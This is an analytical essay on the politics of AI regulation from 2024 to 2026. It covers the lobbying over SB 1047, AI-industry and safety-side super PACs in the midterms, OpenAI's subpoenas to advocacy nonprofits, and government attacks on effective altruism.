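| A new agency could widen the bill's scope after 2026 (a16z letter) | The Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds from January 2027 | True at the time; Wiener later dropped the division |
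| Developers could avoid the bill by leaving California (both firms) | Wiener said it applied to anyone doing business in the state; a16z said the text contained no such rule | Open to legal argument |

a16z's letter overreached on start-ups. It said at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied only to someone retraining a model that the bill already covered. The three companies had trained their models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it. The firm also pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. Raising that much is different from spending it on the computing for a single model.

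a16z had a respectable but uncertain constitutional case against SB 1047. It argued that the bill would burden interstate trade more than it benefited Californians, which can make a state law invalid. It relied on opinions in a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's pork rules, but the Court let those rules stand even though they affected farmers in other states who wanted to sell in California. a16z also said the bill would not reach developers outside California, which makes it harder to see how the burden on other states could be "tremendous". Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and a court might have accepted either point.

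Wiener's letter contained mistakes. He repeated his claim that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, although Anthropic was asking that same month for limits on pre-harm enforcement. He also wrote that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model", although the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division.

Midha said SB 1047 had blindsided start-ups and their investors. Wiener replied that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had contacted, in 2023. He said that by July 2024 neither Y Combinator nor Midha's firm had sent him a detailed proposal. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse AI. No amendment to the bill could have given him that, so earlier talks would probably not have led to agreement.

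### Fei-Fei Li's article

Li built ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern AI boom, so people in Congress had good reason to listen to her. Her August 2024 article in *Fortune* left out a16z's stake in her new company, which Lovely valued at $1 billion.

*Fortune* should have disclosed the investment, because readers are entitled to know that the author's investor is leading the campaign she is supporting. Legislators should likewise have known about Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan when he testified. But a16z's investment was no secret, and nobody has produced evidence that the firm asked for the article or saw it in advance. The author's later work on the report behind SB 53, which puts duties on model developers, also suggests that she was not simply repeating the firm's views.

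The article's error about the shutdown duty mattered because politicians relied on it after Wiener had corrected it. He corrected it again on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, but she and her colleagues still cited Li in their letter to Newsom a few days later. Pelosi followed, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress in its own letter against the bill. Lovely described this as laundering a16z's claims through more reputable people. That word implies a plan, but busy politicians trusting a famous scientist would produce the same chain.

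The members' letter also said the bill would make companies follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require companies to follow it. Wiener told Lofgren, more precisely, that the institute had published a detailed draft of the guidance but had not finished it.

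### Opponents with their own reasons

The opponents' best answer to the charge of astroturfing is that many people disliked SB 1047 independently of a16z. Even Lovely named two critics who argued in good faith, Dean Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee.

The strongest evidence that the open-source opposition was not an investor's invention is that Wiener took it seriously enough to revise his bill several times. He told Lofgren that he had made several substantial changes in direct response to the open-source community. He added an advisory council on open-source AI and reserved a seat for one of its members on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division.

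The bill did not cover small founders, but those who hoped to train large models one day also had a reasonable fear that the state might change the rules later. The new agency would have the power to change the computing threshold, which Wiener presented as a strength because the law could adapt as scientists learned more. Some of the best-known academic critics did have commercial interests. Yann LeCun, for example, was Meta's chief AI scientist, but he had argued for open research for years and would probably have opposed the bill from a university.

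The campaign against SB 1047 was mostly not astroturfing by the definition that applies to the bill's sponsors, because its main funders were visible and many of its supporters were real. Its worst fault was inaccuracy, which would have been as bad if all its signatories had been volunteers.

### Leading the Future

After 2024 both sides moved into elections, where they spent far more. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation and national rules in place of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million pledged. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, presented it as a response to a large, well-funded movement to slow AI down.

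That movement had money for research and advocacy but did not yet have a comparable election fund. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Leading the Future was the first big AI super PAC and that the rival network Public First started months later to counter it.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to federal filings reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Leading the Future works through two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. All three must disclose their donors to the Federal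 Election Commission (FEC).

Build American AI, a fourth member of the network, does not disclose its donors. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) describes it as a linked 501(c)(4), a status that lets it keep their names private. When it began advertising, it told lawmakers that national AI standards would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Its public connection to the super PAC suggests what kind of people fund it, but viewers cannot find out whether OpenAI's president or a16z paid for a particular advertisement.

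Leading the Future's own figures are larger than those in its filings. The group said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. FEC records show that the super PAC itself raised $50.1 million that year. By July 2026 its three super PACs together had reported $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's site. The $49 million difference could include gifts to Build American AI, which FEC records would not show, and pledges that donors never paid. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

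The network's spending is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. If the allegation is correct, voters could see who funded the super PAC but not where all the money went.

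### Public First and the safety donors

Public First asks for stronger safeguards and has the same structure as its rival, with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026. By the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

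The safety side's disclosure is poor. Anthropic's $20 million is about a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised, and the law does not require the group to name its other donors. Hashim and Irwin reported that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic had given money to the safety groups, and Sledge found a $1 million gift to the super PAC network from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The complaint that Build American AI hid its donors also applies to Public First Action, which has far more money than Build American AI is known to have.

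Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's gift on elections, but the gift frees the group's other income for campaigns. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety had the same effect.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First and other safety groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Money raised | $75.8 million (FEC filings, July 2026) | More than $80 million (Public First Action's own figure, June 2026) |
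| Spent on the Bores primary | $8.2 million against him | $13–15 million for him |
| Spent on all congressional races | About $35 million | About $44 million |

The last row is an estimate. Stan, citing White's tracker, put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by July and about $10 million more on the general election, which leaves roughly $44 million for the safety groups. Their share would be smaller if the $79 million includes groups outside the two camps. Still, the accelerationists probably did not outspend the safety groups in 2026, although many people had expected them to when Leading the Future started.

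Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It combined the money from OpenAI's side and Anthropic's side, and described it all as a small group's attempt to buy influence over its own regulation. Combining them is fair from the point of view of a voter who belongs to neither camp.

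### The campaign against Alex Bores

Both networks focused on Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman," he told Semafor about Leading the Future's attacks.

In June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Sledge found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Of that $21.3 million, $8.2 million was spent against him, which leaves about $13 million spent by his supporters. Stan puts their spending at about $15 million. By either figure, they spent over 50% more than Leading the Future.

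Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the network gained very little on policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". He had an obvious reason to say so after losing, but the network's later spending fits his account. The network put most of its general election money into safe seats, and gave $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

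After this race, other legislators who write AI safety laws can also expect millions of dollars in opposition, and perhaps more in support. In October 2026 Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener for Congress. Wiener had written SB 1047 and SB 53 before Public First existed in its present form, so the gift cannot explain either bill, but critics may reasonably ask how it will affect the next one.

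Neither network did well in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that most Republicans backed by either camp in the closest races lost. White (2026) pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs can still report high success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

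Voters could look up who funded these campaigns, but the advertisements gave them little idea of the motive. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". These slogans use partisan feeling to advance a cause that has little to do with it. This is less deceptive than astroturfing, because nobody pretends that the advertisements come from ordinary voters, but it still obscures the donors' purpose.

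### Who attacked the safety advocates online?

In September 2026, people who had accused others of running a bought campaign faced the same charge. On 8 September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about AI that drew more than 170 million views on X. Many accounts then attacked people who warn about AI as doomers, leftists or agents of effective altruism. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the attacks.

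Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine had circulated for a long time and rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

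He concluded that much of the material came from, or spread through, an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. These included Leading the Future, a16z, the *All-In* podcast and Innovation Council Action, another political group he described as industry-affiliated. He wrote that *All-In*, where David Sacks had talked about "fronts" for effective altruism, had ties to both Innovation Council Action and the White House. He argued that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

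Johnston acknowledged that several of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry and that the ties of some others were uncertain. Those with no known ties included Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few people on the left who think talk of danger is industry hype. Johnston also accepted that many well-funded groups were promoting concern about AI and that they deserved scepticism.

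Another weakness of his method is that he searched for accounts that were attacking AI safety. It is therefore unsurprising that he found them attacking it heavily, and his figures cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with ties to the industry. The timing is also weak evidence, because a post that reaches a very large audience will prompt hundreds of people to respond at once, whether or not anyone is directing them. Wang's argument from the dates of two federal bills had the same flaw.

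Johnston was investigating critics of his own movement. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies. His findings deserve the same treatment as Weiss-Blatt's map of grants, because both came from committed opponents and both turned out to be largely right about who was connected to whom.

Most of the organisations he listed were posting under their own names, so a reader who sees a16z or the White House attack effective altruism knows whose opinion it is. The better candidate for astroturfing on his list is Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group against AI regulation. He describes it as funded by dark money, meaning its donors are not public.

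## Subpoenas and government action against the groups

On 19 August 2025, a man brought legal documents from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project. OpenAI wanted the group to name all its donors, with the date and amount of each gift, and to hand over its documents on OpenAI's governance and structure. By October, at least seven nonprofits had revealed that they had received subpoenas from the company, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). A year after the Midas Project received its request, Johnston investigated who was attacking AI safety groups.

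### Why OpenAI could question outsiders

The subpoenas came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015, from becoming a for-profit company. None of the seven groups was a party to the suit. Before an American trial, each side may demand evidence from outsiders as well as from the other side. In federal court, a party's lawyer can sign a subpoena without asking a judge first. A recipient who objects in writing can withhold the disputed documents until a judge orders their release. To get that order, the sender has to show that the documents are relevant to a claim or defence and that producing them would not be too great a burden.

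OpenAI had some reason to look for hidden allies of Musk. In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the company. OpenAI's lawyers later said that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the bid. A judge let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company. OpenAI then asked the nonprofits for donor information and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

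This was the astroturfing charge with a different paymaster. David Sacks and Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed effective altruist donors, whereas OpenAI suspected a business rival, so proof of one theory would do nothing for the other. Several of the requests also went well beyond Musk and Meta:

| Group | What else OpenAI asked for | The group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Communications about SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI" | No money from Musk; refused to hand over any documents |
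| Midas Project | All its donors, and its documents on OpenAI's restructuring | No money from Musk; total income under $75,000 the year before |
| San Francisco Foundation | Everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance | Had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Communications about SB 1047, and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion | None reported |

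The other three recipients were the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

### The questions about SB 53

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy came to the door with two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin personally. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates this to early August, when SB 53 was before the Assembly and about a month from final passage. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill before giving his full account on X. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the merits of the bill.

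The request about SB 53 is the hardest to justify. If Musk's staff had been directing Encode's work on the bill, a request for Encode's communications with Musk would have revealed it. A request for everything Encode had written about SB 53 would also have covered its dealings with legislators and allies, which OpenAI had its own reasons to want to know about. OpenAI had asked California, in a letter to Newsom's office, to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

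Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company "did not oppose SB53" and had only sent comments to align the bill with other standards. This is accurate in that OpenAI did not ask Newsom to veto the bill. But an alternative route to compliance could have removed much of the law's force, so Encode and OpenAI were on opposite sides of an ongoing negotiation when the deputy arrived. There is no sign that the subpoenas changed the bill, which passed comfortably, but they took up the time of a group with three full-time employees during the last weeks of the legislative session.

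### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

Kwon said OpenAI singled out Encode because it had filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider to the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring, and because it had not "fully disclosed" its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information and that it is standard for a sheriff to deliver them. He said the other groups had also appeared to oppose the restructuring, and that Musk could in theory have been backing them.

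Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups could spin as they liked but continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who really funded them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Calvin replied that the company seemed to "have a hard time believing" that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish".

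O'Leary's complaint has some merit. People need to know who funds Encode to judge its independence, and the law does not require it to tell the public, though by October 2026 it listed its funders on its website. But the subpoenas were a poor way to make this information public. Documents produced in a lawsuit normally go to the other side's lawyers, often under a confidentiality order, so voters might have learned nothing from them. The people most likely to benefit worked for a company that SB 53 would regulate.

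The broad demands also burdened the groups even when they handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not buy legal insurance afterwards, and at least one insurer told him this was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project had published a long critical account of OpenAI based partly on confidential conversations with former employees, and the requested documents might have named them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to Musk's lawsuit. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

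Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him on what was already public, and could have engaged more productively on SB 53. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, condemned the company's "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in policy work but praised other things it did.

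### What the court did, and what OpenAI found

In August 2025 the judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much discovery the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". The judge was sceptical about the scope of the discovery, but the remark was not a ruling that the subpoenas were improper.

American courts have also given political groups some protection from such demands. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to reveal its members. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California applied the same principle in a lawsuit over Proposition 8, a ballot measure against same-sex marriage, and shielded the campaigners' private messages about strategy. Under that decision, a party seeking such messages must show that they are highly relevant to its case.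 OpenAI would have had trouble showing this for Encode's messages about SB 53, because its own case was about the company's charitable mission.

Encode told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents, because Musk did not fund it. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman in October. A company that expected the documents to expose a conspiracy would usually have asked the judge to enforce the subpoena. The lawsuit continued, and in January 2026 the court sent it to a jury trial set for late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

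Neither Kwon nor O'Leary produced evidence that Musk had paid for any of the seven groups' campaigns against the restructuring, and reporting on the subpoenas has not revealed any. The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception to the denials because Musk gave it $10 million, but he announced that gift publicly in 2015, a decade before the subpoenas.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress had started asking about the same network in 2023. On 14 December that year, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about research grants it planned to make for the new US AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had announced no competition for the money and had not been open about its plans, and they warned that outside groups doing AI safety research often "hide behind secrecy". The expected partner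 was RAND, which *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* describes as tied to technology billionaires and effective altruism. The complaint about competition would have been fair whoever RAND's donors were. The committee had itself taken on a Horizon fellow, so it was not hostile to the network as such.

In mid-2024, Senator Ted Cruz opened an inquiry into federal AI staff paid by outsiders. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, and gave them until 15 July to reply. President Biden's executive order had required more than 100 actions on AI, and agencies said they had finished all those due by April after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz inferred that they must have relied on fellows paid by outsiders, and he named Dustin Moskovitz as one of the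 funders in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*. The agencies could also have given much of the work to existing staff.

Cruz was then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could request documents but not compel anyone to produce them. He became chairman in early January 2025, but the administration he was questioning left office later that month. The inquiry apparently ended without public findings.

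In his most serious letter, which FedScoop dates to 21 November 2024, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. GovAI is a British nonprofit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Wilful failure to register is a crime, so this letter came closer than any of the others to requesting a prosecution.

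The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) sets out Cruz's evidence. GovAI had spoken at a Senate forum on AI, commented on federal proposals, met policymakers in Washington and was about to host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Its American branch had only a "virtual office", and its leaders lived in Britain. These facts justify asking whether the act applies, because it is very broadly worded. But Cruz cited no instruction or payment from the British government, and his reading of the law could also cover the American offices of many foreign universities and charities. GovAI denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*.

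The letter is hard to reconcile with the doomer charge. Cruz complained that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Deborah Raji and other critics of Open Philanthropy's network had complained that it drew attention away from such problems. No prosecution followed, and one became very unlikely in February 2025, when the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage for a foreign government.

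### The executive order on state AI laws

The accusation came closest to official policy in November 2025, when the White House circulated a six-page draft executive order against state AI laws. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the draft blamed these laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had used a very similar phrase about Anthropic a month earlier. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* includes a passage calling these proponents "responsible for inciting" laws such as those in California and Colorado. The draft also dismisses SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk.

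Colorado was a bad example because a strategy based on fear of catastrophe cannot explain its law, which deals with discrimination by automated systems in decisions on loans and jobs. Such discrimination concerned Timnit Gebru and civil rights groups far more than it did the donors Sacks had in mind.

The White House held the draft back after it leaked and many members of Congress, including some Republicans, objected, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). President Trump signed a revised order on 11 December. The published order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not mention regulatory capture, doomers, effective altruism or SB 53. It gives three reasons for acting: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, some state laws would build ideological bias into AI models, and some reach beyond the state's borders.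 The accusation is also missing from the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the signing, Sacks talked about the number of state bills, more than 1,000 by his count, and the confusion they would cause, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025).

The White House may have cut the passage to placate Republicans. The passage also served no legal purpose. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations, and a court can decide those questions without considering who lobbied for the laws.

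Still, the order could affect the bills in this dispute. Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. Opponents of SB 53 or the RAISE Act could argue that either one fits that description. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money. The task force also had to consult Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, about which laws to challenge. This gave the most prominent accuser a formal part in choosing which state laws to target, but the order imposed nothing on Encode, the Center for AI Safety or their donors.

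Critics of the order could also allege outside drafting. Hendrix noted that Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, had likened the planned task force to a recent Andreessen Horowitz paper on using the Constitution's commerce clause against state AI laws. The firm had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024. As with Utah's HB 286, the resemblance does not establish who wrote the text.

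### Effective altruism as an official villain

In 2026 senior officials began to attack the movement by name. In February Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic had refused, in a contract dispute, to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth also announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' dealings with it. Anthropic challenged this in court.

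That was severe formal action, but the dispute was over the terms on which a supplier would sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth used effective altruism to explain the company's motives and did not accuse it of secretly paying for AI bills.

The broader campaign began in mid-September, after leading figures in AI had called for slower development. The post that set "Americanism" against effective altruism came from the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, a role held by Emil Michael. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Michael traced the push for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology" on Fox News. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated his phrase about a doomer industrial complex. Trump told Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's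 pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week a memo on effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The memo claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in animal suffering. It named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the network's builders, under the heading "The Anthropic knot".

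Anthropic and Open Philanthropy do have family and funding ties. However, Amodei did not found effective altruism. Two Oxford philosophers started the movement, and he has repeatedly said that he does not belong to it. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but according to the reporters it did not directly connect these to Amodei. By this stage the accusation was largely about the movement's values and much less about who had paid for a bill or written it. The accusation had some appeal outside Trump's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

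### Denunciation and formal action

The journalists who covered the September campaign reported no federal investigation, funding ban or prosecution aimed at effective altruist donors or the AI groups they support. The White House did lobby Utah's legislature to drop HB 286.

A month later, in October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records about AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". The agency asked about failures of the companies' own systems, a subject on which SB 1047's sponsors had wanted more reporting, and not about who had paid for AI safety campaigns. The inquiry fits poorly with the president's claim that the danger was a hoax.

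In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like but may not use their powers to coerce others into cutting ties with it. The September posts and Michael's interview count as permitted criticism. They could still frighten donors, or charities that depend on federal grants, because the speakers controlled large budgets. The administration would break the rule if, for example, it threatened a bank or a university for working with Coefficient Giving.

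Supporters of the inquiries can reasonably say that nobody had forced these groups to explain themselves before. Cruz had found a gap in the reporting of staff paid by outside sources, and it was fair to ask about Encode's donors. But the demands applied to only one side of the debate. A rule meant to ensure transparency would require agencies to report every fellow paid by an outside source, and would require Build American AI to name its donors along with Public First Action and Encode. Neither OpenAI's subpoenas nor Trump's order would have imposed those requirements.
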